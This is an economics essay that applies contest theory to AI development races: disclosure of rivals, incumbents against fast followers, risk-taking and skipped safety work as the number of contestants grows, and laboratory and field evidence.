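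The promise matters because Lim and Matros find that an organiser who can decide after seeing the number will always reveal it. If the organiser wants high effort and contestants would spend 20.3 without an announcement, it gains by revealing the number when each has only one or two rivals. Contestants would then take silence to mean that they have no rivals, or three or four, and would spend only about 15. The organiser would therefore do better to reveal three or four rivals as well, so a contestant who heard nothing would conclude that they were alone.

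Revealing the number of contestants can change the average highest effort even when average total effort stays the same. With five potential contestants who each take part half the time, the highest effort averages 19.6 if the number is secret and 18.2 if it is public, because a lone contestant who doesn't know it is alone keeps working. If each takes part three quarters of the time, the average is higher when the number is public, at 19.3 against 18.8, because contestants are rarely alone and those who learn that they are in a small field try harder. *Population uncertainty and revealing contestants* (2021) reports the same pattern in a contest whose bidders arrive at random, where revealing the number raises the winner's payment when many bidders are expected and lowers it when few are.

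Average total effort can also change if extra effort becomes harder or easier to produce. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011), in *On disclosure policy in contests with stochastic entry*, studied contests in which effort x buys f(x) tickets. The result depends on the function H(x) = f(x)/f′(x), where f′(x) is the number of tickets that one more unit of effort buys. With k known rivals, equilibrium effort satisfies

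H(x) = V·k/(k + 1)²

If the number of contestants is secret, the right-hand side becomes its average, so the average of H is the same whether the number is secret or announced. If H is a straight line, as in Tullock's formula, where H(x) = x/r, average effort is the same too. Concealing the number raises average effort if H gets steeper as effort rises, and lowers it if H gets flatter.

*When to disclose the number of contestants* (Jiao, Ke and Liu, 2022) applies the same reasoning to the cost of effort when contestants choose whether to enter. Concealing the number of contestants produces more effort if each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Disclosing it produces more if each additional unit costs less, as it might when practice makes work easier. Average spending on effort is the same whether or not the number is disclosed. *On Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions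 with Stochastic Entry* (Chen, Jiang and Knyazev, 2015) reaches the same conclusion about costs for the all-pay auction.

Rising costs seem more likely in AI research. In Gan's model, cost rises with the square of speed. If companies' chances of winning equalled their shares of total speed, secrecy in the example with four possible rivals would raise average speed by about 3.5% without changing average spending. Nearly all of this gain comes from the chance that a company is alone and doesn't know it.

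### Laboratory tests

Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2016), in *Contests with group size uncertainty*, tested the theory in a lottery contest where chance decided who took part. They compared small and large pools of potential contestants, each with a low and a high probability of taking part. Effort mostly changed as the theory predicts and was close to the predicted amounts, which is unusual because people in laboratory contests typically spend far more than the equilibrium amount. The exception was the large pool with a high probability of taking part, where contestants had little chance of being alone and overspent substantially.

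*Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) reports a second experiment, in which people chose whether to enter. The 216 participants at Florida State University were divided into 36 fixed groups of six. In each round, a participant could enter a lottery contest for 120 points or stay out and receive 6 points in some groups and 48 in others. In half of the groups, entrants learned how many people had entered before they chose their effort. The table compares the predictions with average behavior in rounds 26 to 40, when participants had experience of the game.

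| Payment for staying out | Number of entrants | Entry rate, predicted | Entry rate, observed | Effort per entrant, predicted | Effort per entrant, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Announced | 77% | 57% | 19.9 | 35.4 |
| 6 | Secret | 77% | 48% | 19.9 | 44.6 |
| 48 | Announced | 23% | 37% | 20.5 | 45.7 |
| 48 | Secret | 23% | 36% | 20.5 | 28.9 |

As predicted, fewer people entered when staying out paid more. The prediction that disclosing the number of entrants wouldn't affect effort held only partly. When staying out paid 6, disclosure raised entry, but the difference in effort wasn't statistically significant. When staying out paid 48, entrants who knew the number spent over 50% more than those who didn't, and total effort was also significantly higher.

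Almost all of that increase came from small fields. Entrants who learned they were alone spent nothing in 34 of 35 cases. Those who learned they had one rival spent almost 70 points, although the equilibrium is 30 and even a certain win would have returned only 120. With five entrants, overspending fell to about 50%. Boosey and colleagues explain this pattern by suggesting that entrants both enjoyed winning and regretted having given up the 48 points. Other groups, which were offered 16 points for staying out, behaved roughly as this explanation predicts.

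Another experiment supports the idea that regret matters. In *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, Stäbler (2024) randomly determined who took part, so nobody gave up a payment to enter. Average effort didn't differ detectably between contestants who were told how many rivals they had and those who weren't, even when the chance of being alone was 32% or 56%. The comparison isn't exact, because contestants could also pay to damage their rivals' performance. Secrecy raised the group's combined performance whenever the chance of being alone was at least 6%, since lone contestants who didn't know they were alone kept working and suffered no sabotage.

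*Three Experimental Studies on the Design of Contests and Auctions* (Liu, 2021) also tested the prediction with different costs of effort, in an experiment with 288 students at Wuhan University. Announcing the number of contestants raised total effort by 18% when each additional unit of effort cost less than the last, and made almost no difference when every unit cost the same. When each additional unit cost more than the last, total effort was 13% lower with disclosure, as predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This last case is the closest to AI research, and the laboratory evidence for it is still weak.

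### Undisclosed AI projects

In a lottery contest, a company that suspects it has a secret rival spends less if it also has known rivals, but more if it has none. Suppose three equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each thinks there is a 50% chance of a secret fourth. Each spends about 20.5, less than the 22.2 it would spend if it were sure there were only three. A company with no known rival would spend nothing if it were sure it was alone, so even a small suspicion raises its spending.

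A secret project usually knows about the public ones, which makes the uncertainty one-sided. Suppose a public company and a possible secret project both value the prize at 100, and the project exists with probability q. In a lottery contest, the equilibrium efforts are

public company = V·q²/(1 + q)²

secret project = V·q/(1 + q)²

When q is one half, the public company spends 11.1 and the secret project, if it exists, spends 22.2 and wins two thirds of the time. If everyone knew whether the project existed, both would spend 25 when it did, and the public company would spend nothing when it didn't. Average total effort would rise from 22.2 to 25, but average highest effort would fall from 16.7 to 12.5. Publicity would therefore look harmful to someone worried about total effort but helpful if their concern were the leader's effort. *Disclosure policy in Tullock contests with asymmetric stochastic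 entry* (Fu, Lu and Zhang, 2016) finds more generally that, with two unequal contestants, the policy that better balances the competition produces more total effort.

The secret project has a strong reason to stay secret here, because its average gain would fall from 44.4 to 25 if the public company knew about it. A voluntary disclosure rule would therefore probably miss the projects that matter most.

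Concealing contestants' abilities can raise effort even when concealing their number has no effect on average. In an all-pay model where the organiser knows the contestants' abilities, Fu, Jiao and Lu (2014) found that concealing those abilities always raises expected total effort. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, consider an organiser who can reveal both the number of entrants and how much each values winning. They find that individuals competing in an all-pay auction invest more if the organiser reveals neither.

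How much a rival's ability matters depends on how decisive the contest is. For example, a public company that values the prize at 100 might discover a rival. In a lottery contest, it spends 20.4 if the rival values the prize at 40 and 24.9 if the rival values it at 90, so most of the change in its effort comes from learning that the rival exists. In an all-pay auction, it spends an average of 20 against the first rival and 45 against the second. Evidence of a hidden data center might establish that a rival exists, but if a narrow technical lead wins the whole market, the company's response would depend mostly on how good the rival's models are.

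## Does it matter who enters first? Incumbents and fast followers

In many races, one company, the incumbent, is already spending when another decides whether to join. A fast follower is a later entrant that quickly gains on the leaders, often at lower cost because it can copy what worked. If followers can see how much the incumbent has spent, the incumbent may spend extra to keep them out. An incumbent facing possible entry can then spend more than two competing companies would.

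### Spending to keep a follower out

Suppose an incumbent and a follower both value the prize at 100 in a lottery contest. The incumbent spends x and can't change it later. The follower sees x, then decides whether to pay the entry cost F and compete. If it enters, it spends 10√x − x, the best reply given earlier for the lottery contest. Total effort is then 10√x, so the follower wins with probability 1 − √x/10, and its gain before the entry cost is

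100 − 10√x − (10√x − x) = (10 − √x)²

The follower enters only if this is more than F, so the incumbent can keep it out by spending (10 − √F)².

If the incumbent exerts effort x and lets the follower in, it wins with probability √x/10 and gains 10√x − x. This gain is highest at x = 25, where it is also 25. If the incumbent keeps the follower out, it wins for certain and gains 100 − (10 − √F)². At F = 4, keeping the follower out takes an effort of 64 and leaves a gain of 36, so the incumbent does it. At F = 1, it would take 81 and leave only 19, so the incumbent lets the follower in. Each then exerts an effort of 25, for a total of 50.

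| Entry cost | Effort that keeps the follower out | Incumbent's gain from doing so | What happens | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 19 | Follower enters | 50 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 26.3 | Follower stays out | 73.7 |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | Follower stays out | 64 |
| 9 | 49 | 51 | Follower stays out | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | Follower stays out | 25 |

As the entry cost falls, the incumbent has to exert more effort to keep others out. When the cost reaches about 1.8, the incumbent stops trying to keep them out, and its effort drops from 75 to 25.

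The number of potential followers matters even if none of them enters. Suppose F is 1 and many followers could enter instead of one. If the incumbent spends 25, seven of them enter and its gain falls below 3. It does best by spending 81, which keeps them all out and leaves a gain of 19. Etro (2004), in *Innovation by Leaders*, finds a similar pattern in patent races, where an incumbent that commits first invests more than any other firm when entry is free, but less when barriers protect it.

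All of this holds only if the incumbent cannot take back its spending. If it could cut its effort to 25 once the follower arrived, the follower would expect that and enter. A data center is a fairly convincing commitment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner has little reason to close it when a rival appears. But the same chips can serve customers, so a data center commits a company more firmly to staying in the market than to doing research quickly.

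### Favorites and underdogs

With two equal contestants and no entry cost, each spends 25 whether or not one of them goes first. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved for a wider class of contests that a contestant gains nothing by committing first against one equal rival, but does gain against two or more.

Order also matters when two contestants are unequal. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favorite who can commit first spends more than it would if both chose at once, while an underdog who commits first spends less. For example, suppose the favorite values the prize at 150 and the underdog values it at 100:

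| Who chooses first | Favorite spends | Underdog spends | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Favorite | 56.3 | 18.8 | 75 |
| Underdog | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |

If the favorite goes first, it has a reason to put in extra effort, because that discourages the underdog. The underdog would hold back if it went first, since extra effort would provoke the favorite. Both are best off when the underdog goes first. The favorite then gains 66.7 instead of 56.3, and the underdog gains 16.7 instead of 6.3. A strong company that announces its spending plans early may therefore be giving up a more profitable race with less spending.

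Laboratory subjects behaved partly as Dixit predicted. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favorites who moved first spent more than they would in the simultaneous equilibrium. Underdogs often chose the best reply, and total spending was significantly higher than when nobody could commit.

### Why visible effort raises the total

With three or more equal contestants, letting later ones see what earlier ones have spent always raises total effort in a lottery contest, as Hinnosaar (2024) proved in *Optimal sequential contests*. For a prize of 100, the possible orders give these results:

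| Order | Individual efforts | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 22.2, 22.2, 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Two incumbents, then one follower | 28.1, 28.1, 18.8 | 75 |
| One incumbent, then two followers | 37.5, 18.8, 18.8 | 75 |
| One after another | 35.9, 26.3, 16.7 | 78.9 |

As shown earlier, when a third equal contestant joins two others and all choose at once, each of the original two cuts its effort from 25 to 22.2. In the second row, the original two move first and expect the newcomer to react to what they spend, so each instead raises its effort from 25 to 28.1. Whether a newcomer makes the existing contestants work harder can therefore depend entirely on whether they expect it and can commit to their effort before it does.

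A contestant who spends x gains x·(V/X − 1), where V is the value of the prize and X is total effort. If it could spend more without raising X, because later rivals cut back by the same amount, it would always gain. It therefore raises its spending until rivals no longer cut back enough to make a further increase worthwhile, and at that point extra effort by early movers raises total effort. Hinnosaar calculates that five contestants moving one after another spend more in total than 24 who all move at once.

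Early movers spend and gain more than later ones, but even the first can be worse off when rivals see its effort. When three contestants move one after another, the first gains 9.6, less than the 11.1 each would gain if all three chose at once. A single incumbent gains 12.5 if its two followers choose at the same time. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, notes that the best disclosure rule depends on whether the organiser wants more effort, as in research, or less, as in lobbying.

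Nelson (2019), in *Deterrence in sequential contests*, found in the laboratory that leaders discouraged the last mover in three-player contests but not in two-player ones, as the theory predicts.

These results assume that each contestant chooses its effort once and that others can see that effort. But AI companies keep revising their budgets, and rivals can see their finished models more clearly than the effort behind them.

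The advantage of moving early also disappears in an all-pay auction. Take the earlier contestants who value the prize at 100 and 40. If the stronger one goes first, it spends 40, which the other can't profitably beat, and total effort is 40 instead of the 28 expected when both move at once. If the weaker one goes first, it spends nothing, because the stronger one would outbid any amount worth spending, and total effort is close to zero. *Contests with sequential entry and incomplete information* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2024) finds that when contestants' abilities are private, later movers always do better on average, because they know what they have to beat. If contestants can choose when to move, they all wait until the last period.

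Going first is also less attractive if followers can learn from earlier effort. In Guerra and Parisi's *Second, But Not Last* (2024), three contestants move in turn, and a share of earlier effort counts towards later contestants' chances. A share of 10% is enough to remove the first mover's advantage. The first contestant then gains less than either of the others, and total effort falls from about 79 to 69. Above about 10%, the paper's formulas show the last contestant gaining the most, so they don't support its conclusion that moving second is best.

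### Protecting a monopoly or replacing oneself

An incumbent may value the next breakthrough more or less than a newcomer does. Suppose its monopoly earns 100. Developing a new product first would raise that to 110, but if a follower developed it first, the two would share the market, with the incumbent earning 30 and the follower 40. Winning is worth 80 to the incumbent (110 − 30) and 40 to the follower (40 − 0).

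Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent in this position will outspend the newcomer to protect its monopoly, because one monopolist usually earns more than two competitors together. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, notes that this argument holds only if the biggest spender is almost certain to win, there is no other way into the market, and the newcomer can't sell its invention to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in a *Comment* on the original paper, showed that if inventions can be sold, whoever does research most efficiently wins the race, and the incumbent never outspends a better researcher just to keep it out.

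Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 by modelling research as uncertain. Suppose the new product would earn 150 and make the old one worthless. The follower has no existing profit to lose, so success is worth 150 to it. The incumbent already earns 100 from the old product, so success adds only 50 if the follower is unlikely to succeed soon. The incumbent therefore invests less. Economists call this the replacement effect. It weakens when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, and Gilbert reports that in plausible examples of such cases the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the follower.

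Both arguments assume that a monopoly lasts. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. An AI company that stopped improving would therefore soon lose much of its advantage. That leaves it little to lose by replacing its own product, which weakens Reinganum's reason for incumbents to go slowly. It also can't gain a lasting monopoly by winning the next round, which weakens Gilbert and Newbery's reason for incumbents to outspend everyone.

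### When a follower can leapfrog

Some followers give up even when they have almost as good a chance as the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with experience. The race is profitable for one firm but not for two. If both stay in, the firm that started first, even by a single day, will be the first to reach the point where it would rather continue than quit, whatever the other does. The second firm would then have to leave at a loss, and because it foresees this, it leaves at the start.

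The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues consider research in two stages, such as finding a workable concept and then developing it. A firm that is behind in the first stage has a reason to stay in the race because it may still finish that stage first, which could force the leader out. The follower also has a reason to compete if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay, because it can overtake the leader before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks, this reason disappears.

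A leader's experience can also reduce its effort. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's past research keeps raising its chance of success, so the leader can cut back and rely on what it knows while the follower spends more to catch up. When extra experience brings diminishing returns, the follower always outspends the leader.

AI development has had at least one change of stage. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests. Models had previously improved mainly through larger training runs, and being behind on those mattered less once there was a new way to improve. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the prospect of such changes keeps followers in the race, so the leader still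 has a reason to hurry.

### What it costs to follow in AI

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

This is the cost of running a model, though, and a follower must develop one first. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also measures running costs, and cites other estimates that they fall about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and performance level. Cheaper models probably help followers, who can use them to write code and produce training data, but none of these figures measures how fast the cost of entry falls.

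The cost of leading is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include spending on serving customers, so they overstate spending on the race.

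Whether following gets cheaper depends on how far behind the follower is willing to fall. Suppose the cost of developing a leading model quadruples every year, while the cost of reproducing any given model falls to a third. If this year's best model costs 100 to develop, last year's cost 25 and now costs about 8 to reproduce. A year later, the leader pays 400 and a follower that stays one year behind pays about 33. The follower's cost remains a twelfth of the leader's, so it also quadruples every year.

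The cost of entry therefore falls for a company that is content with a fixed level of capability but rises for one that wants to stay close to the lead. In the deterrence example, the incumbent's decision depends on the entry cost as a share of the prize. With a single follower, the incumbent stops trying to keep it out when the entry cost falls below about 1.8% of the prize, or $18 billion for a prize worth $1 trillion.

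### What leaders did after each entry

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. The company says it built its first large computing cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which was competitive with the leading models of the time. Within ten days, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Developing such models takes months, so Grok 3's release can't have prompted the work on them and at most affected when they came out.

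DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, is a more plausible cause. DeepSeek put the chip rental for the final training run of R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward, and OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31. But OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers, the day after R1 appeared, which was too soon for them to have prepared it in response.

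Meta had competed for years before it rebuilt its effort in June 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, and offered researchers at rival companies very large pay packages. *Wired* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was adjusting pay in response. This is the clearest evidence of cause among these cases, because someone at the incumbent linked its pay changes to Meta's offers. However, it is evidence about spending, and paying the same researchers more raises the cost of the race without necessarily adding any research.

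Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, on December 1, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo competes on price and isn't close to taking the lead, so it resembles the weak newcomer who has no effect on the top two in an all-pay auction. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it would bear part of the loss if Ergo took Anthropic's customers. It is too early to see how the leaders will respond.

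The leaders' spending has grown greatly since 2023, and several well-funded rivals entered in the same period. A more valuable prize could explain both, as in the free-entry model, so this doesn't prove that the rivals made the leaders spend more. Budgets set just before and just after an unexpected entry would be better evidence, especially if the newcomer's direct competitors changed their plans more than other companies did.

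## Do more rivals produce harder work or bigger gambles?

A contestant can respond to competition by working harder or by taking a bigger gamble. When only the best result wins, second place is worth no more than last, so a method that usually fails but occasionally does very well can be better than a reliable one. More rivals make the risky method more attractive, because it is more likely that one of them will do unusually well and beat an ordinary result.

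### A safe method and a risky one

Suppose each contestant chooses between two methods that require the same effort. The safe one always scores 1. The risky one scores 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise scores 0, so it averages only 0.6. The highest score wins, and tied contestants are equally likely to win.

A contestant who gambles while all the others play safe wins 30% of the time, however many rivals there are. If that contestant also plays safe, it wins 1/n of the time, where n is the number of contestants. That is 50% with two contestants and 33% with three, so nobody gambles. With four it is 25%, so gambling becomes the better choice.

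That doesn't mean all four will gamble. If three of them do, all three fail 34% of the time (0.7³), and a fourth who plays safe then wins. That is better than the 25% it would get by joining them. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contestant gambles with a probability q that makes both methods equally good:

(1 − 0.3q)^n − (0.7q)^n = 1 − q

The left side is the chance that the winner played safe, which happens when nobody scores 2 and not everybody scores 0. If both methods are equally good, that chance must equal the chance that any one contestant plays safe.

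| Contestants | Chance that each gambles | Average score | Average best score | Failed gambles on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.68 | 1.69 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.60 | 1.77 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.60 | 1.84 | 4.9 |

Adding a third contestant has no effect here, but adding a fourth has a large one. With seven or more, everyone gambles, so further rivals can't make anyone take more risk. A buyer who needs only the best result would welcome the gambling. It is a problem if each failure can hurt outsiders, because the average number of failures rises from zero with three contestants to almost five with seven.

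### How many contestants can win

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, find that a contestant does better with a wider spread of possible results if fewer than half of the contestants win. A narrower spread is better if more than half win.

For example, suppose all contestants' results follow the same bell curve, and one contestant doubles its spread without changing its average:

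| Contestants | Winners | Chance of winning with the usual spread | Chance with double the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 65% |

Adding contestants encourages risk-taking if the number of winners stays the same, but not if it grows in proportion. If three of four AI companies could earn a good profit, each would mainly want to avoid coming last, and gambling would make coming last more likely.

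When few contestants can win, Gaba and colleagues find that a contestant should also make its results less correlated with those of its rivals. In the earlier example, each gamble succeeded or failed independently. If all the gambles depended on the same idea, they would all fail together 70% of the time, and a lone contestant that played safe would then win, so it would never be an equilibrium for everyone to gamble, even with a hundred contestants.

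### Risk in place of effort

Gambling can also replace work. In Hvide (2002), *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, contestants choose both their average result and its spread. Raising the average takes effort, but Seel and Strack (2012) note in *Gambling in Contests* that widening the spread takes none in this model. In the only equilibrium, contestants take excessive risk and make little effort.

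If there is no limit on how unpredictable contestants can make their results, one who does no work can gamble enough to finish far ahead of a rival about half the time. The rival's hard work barely changes those odds, so the rival has little reason to keep working hard. This can happen with only two contestants.

Hvide's solution is to give the top prize to the most moderate result, which can sustain high effort and low risk. An employer might be able to do that, but customers are unlikely to choose the most average AI model.

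Sharing the prize among several winners would discourage gambling, though it may also discourage work. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants choose both their effort and how luck affects their results. For a wide range of effort costs, giving the whole prize to the best performer still produces the most effort. This result compares ways of dividing a prize when contestants can gamble. It doesn't show that gambling is harmless, so it doesn't contradict Hvide.

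### Weaker contestants gamble first

A contestant who would otherwise lose has the most to gain from luck. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, find that contestants in a weak position should make their results as variable as possible, and those in a strong position as predictable as possible. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) argues that stiffer competition increases the incentive to take risks, particularly for weaker competitors.

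A larger field can make an able contestant less likely to win. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) study contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals', and who choose only how much risk to take. If everyone plays safe, an able contestant always beats a weak one. A gamble beats any safe result if it succeeds and loses to any safe result if it fails.

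In their example, half of all potential contestants are able, and a gamble succeeds 25% of the time for an able contestant and 20% for a weak one. With two contestants, a weak one that plays safe wins 25% of the time, because its rival may also be weak. It therefore doesn't gamble, and an able contestant wins unless both are weak, which makes its side's chance 75%. With three contestants, playing safe would give a weak one only an 8% chance, so it gambles. The able contestants still play safe, but the chance that one of them wins falls to 66.5%. (The working paper gives 48.5%, because its formula counts only two of the three ways to draw each mixed field. Its other figures imply 66.5%.)

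With a very large field, everyone gambles and an able contestant wins about 56% of the time. Hvide and Kristiansen conclude that an organiser who wants an able winner may do better with two contestants than with many.

Raising the quality of the field can have the same effect. With two contestants, weak contestants start gambling when the share of able ones passes 60%. At that point, the chance that the winner is able drops from 84% to about 74%.

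### Gambling without seeing the rivals

Seel and Strack study contestants who gamble without seeing how their rivals are doing. Each starts with the same amount, which then moves up and down at random. Contestants can keep going for as long as they like but must stop if their amount reaches zero. Whoever stops with the most wins.

Suppose the gamble is fair, so that contestants neither gain nor lose on average. In equilibrium, each must be equally willing to stop or continue, which requires its chance of winning to rise in proportion to the amount it has. With n contestants who start with 100, the chance that one finishes with x or less is

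(x/(100n))^(1/(n−1))

for any x up to 100n. More contestants mean a higher possible top result, but also many more near-total losses:

| Contestants | Highest possible result | Median result | Chance of losing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 5% |
| 3 | 300 | 75 | 18% |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 29% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 60% |

The average result is 100 in every row. With ten contestants, most lose nearly everything, and a few finish with several times their starting amount.

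Contestants keep gambling even when they expect to lose money. With two contestants, Seel and Strack's formula gives a maximum average loss of about 8.6% of the starting amount. The loss is largest when the gamble is only slightly unfavorable, because contestants continue for a long time. If the gamble loses money about eleven times as fast, they stop much sooner and lose only about 1.5% on average.

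A contestant that starts behind takes more risk. If it starts with 50, its rival starts with 100, and the gambles are fair, it gambles until it has either caught up or lost everything, with an equal chance of each. If it catches up, it follows the same strategy as its rival and has an even chance of winning, so it wins 25% of the time overall. A company far behind the leading AI developers might prefer an unproven research method to a reliable one that would leave it in fourth place.

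A laboratory test by Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2021), *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests*, found excessive risk-taking under every condition it tried.

### Experiments with more and fewer rivals

People may gamble more against more rivals, even when gambling lowers their chance of winning. In Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), *No guts, no glory*, participants started each of 15 rounds with 100 units and could bet any part of them. A bet had a 20% chance of paying four times its value and was otherwise lost. The participant with the most units won a cash prize. Because a bet succeeds less than a quarter of the time, betting nothing is the best strategy with either two or four contestants.

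The average bet was 17.8 with two contestants and 36.7 with four. Participants correctly bet nothing 63% of the time in pairs and 28% of the time in groups of four. The difference in average bets wasn't statistically significant in the first round, but it grew as people in pairs learned to stop betting. By the last round, 75% of them bet nothing, compared with 28% in groups of four.

When groups of four also learned how many units each round's winner had, the average bet rose to 50.5. This information mostly draws attention to gambles that paid off. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires taking risks.

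*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared groups of two with groups of eight under two rules. Each participant chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Ninety-nine boxes each held a chip that counted towards the participant's score, and the other box wiped out the whole score and carried a small penalty. Opening 40 boxes therefore meant a 40% chance of losing the whole score.

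| Rule | Players | Boxes opened, predicted | Boxes opened, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning equals share of total score | 2 | 25 | 36.3 |
| Chance of winning equals share of total score | 8 | 38 | 34.8 |
| Highest score wins | 2 | 45 | 37.7 |
| Highest score wins | 8 | 61 | 51.0 |

Spadoni and Potters found that players took significantly more risk in larger contests when the highest score was certain to win, but not when it could lose. Theory predicts an increase under both rules. The experiment had only six groups of eight under each rule, so it could have missed a modest effect under the second.

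Investment funds face a similar contest outside the laboratory, because those with the highest returns attract most of the new money the following year. Eriksen and Kvaløy cite evidence that some funds take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers. This supports the view that rankings encourage gambling, but it doesn't establish that funds gamble more when they have more rivals.

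### When skipping safety work is a gamble

Skipping safety work is a gamble if a failure would take the company out of the race. For example, a company that releases a model without full testing may gain two months on its rivals, or it may have to withdraw the model and lose its customers. If skipping the work is certain to save time and any harm doesn't change who wins, it is just a way to go faster.

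To see how much this matters, suppose that skipping safety work raises a company's score from 1 to 2 for certain. It also costs the company 30% of the prize's value, win or lose, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust. If everyone skips it, each company wins 1/n of the time and pays that cost. A company that is careful wins nothing but also pays nothing. Everyone therefore skips safety work with two or three companies, but with four, the 25% chance of winning no longer covers the cost and some become careful. The table compares this with the original gamble:

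| Companies | Chance that each skips safety work if it is a gamble | Chance that each skips it if it only adds speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 45% | 83% |
| 5 | 81% | 66% |
| 6 | 99% | 54% |
| 7 | 100% | 47% |

When skipping safety work only adds speed, it works like effort in a contest between equals, and each company skips less as rivals join. But if the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, a company may lose almost nothing by skipping safety work. In that case, every company in this example skips it, however many rivals it has. Many models of AI races treat haste as a source of speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, a company's progress depends only on the pace it chooses.

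Real decisions can involve both speed and a gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave pairs of people this kind of choice in a game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development moved them 1.5. The winner's chance of a setback rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

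Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% did not detectably change how often people chose unsafe development. They chose it more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind. More rivals could strengthen both effects, because at least one would be more likely to be ahead or to have just made an unsafe choice. But the experiment always had two players, and these patterns came from exploratory analysis.

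Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play versions of the same game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models may not have understood the game well enough for the results to reveal much about strategy. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

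## What experiments and field data show about the number of rivals

In most laboratory lottery contests, total effort rises as contestants are added, as theory predicts, but individual effort doesn't always fall. Data from online programming contests suggest that an extra rival discourages most contestants but makes the best ones try harder.

### Laboratory contests

The simplest test is to run the same lottery contest with groups of different sizes. For *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) did this in Pittsburgh with groups of two, four and nine. About 50 people took part in each version, playing ten rounds with new rivals each time. In each round they received 1,200 tokens and could spend any number of them competing for a prize of 1,000 tokens, worth $10.

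| Contestants | Predicted individual effort | Observed individual effort | Observed total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 331 | 662 |
| 4 | 188 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 2,935 |

Individual effort hardly changed with group size, and the small differences weren't statistically significant. Total effort therefore rose much faster with group size than predicted, and groups of nine together spent almost three times the value of the prize. The average member of a group of nine lost about 215 tokens per round. Given how much the others spent, the best choice was to spend nothing.

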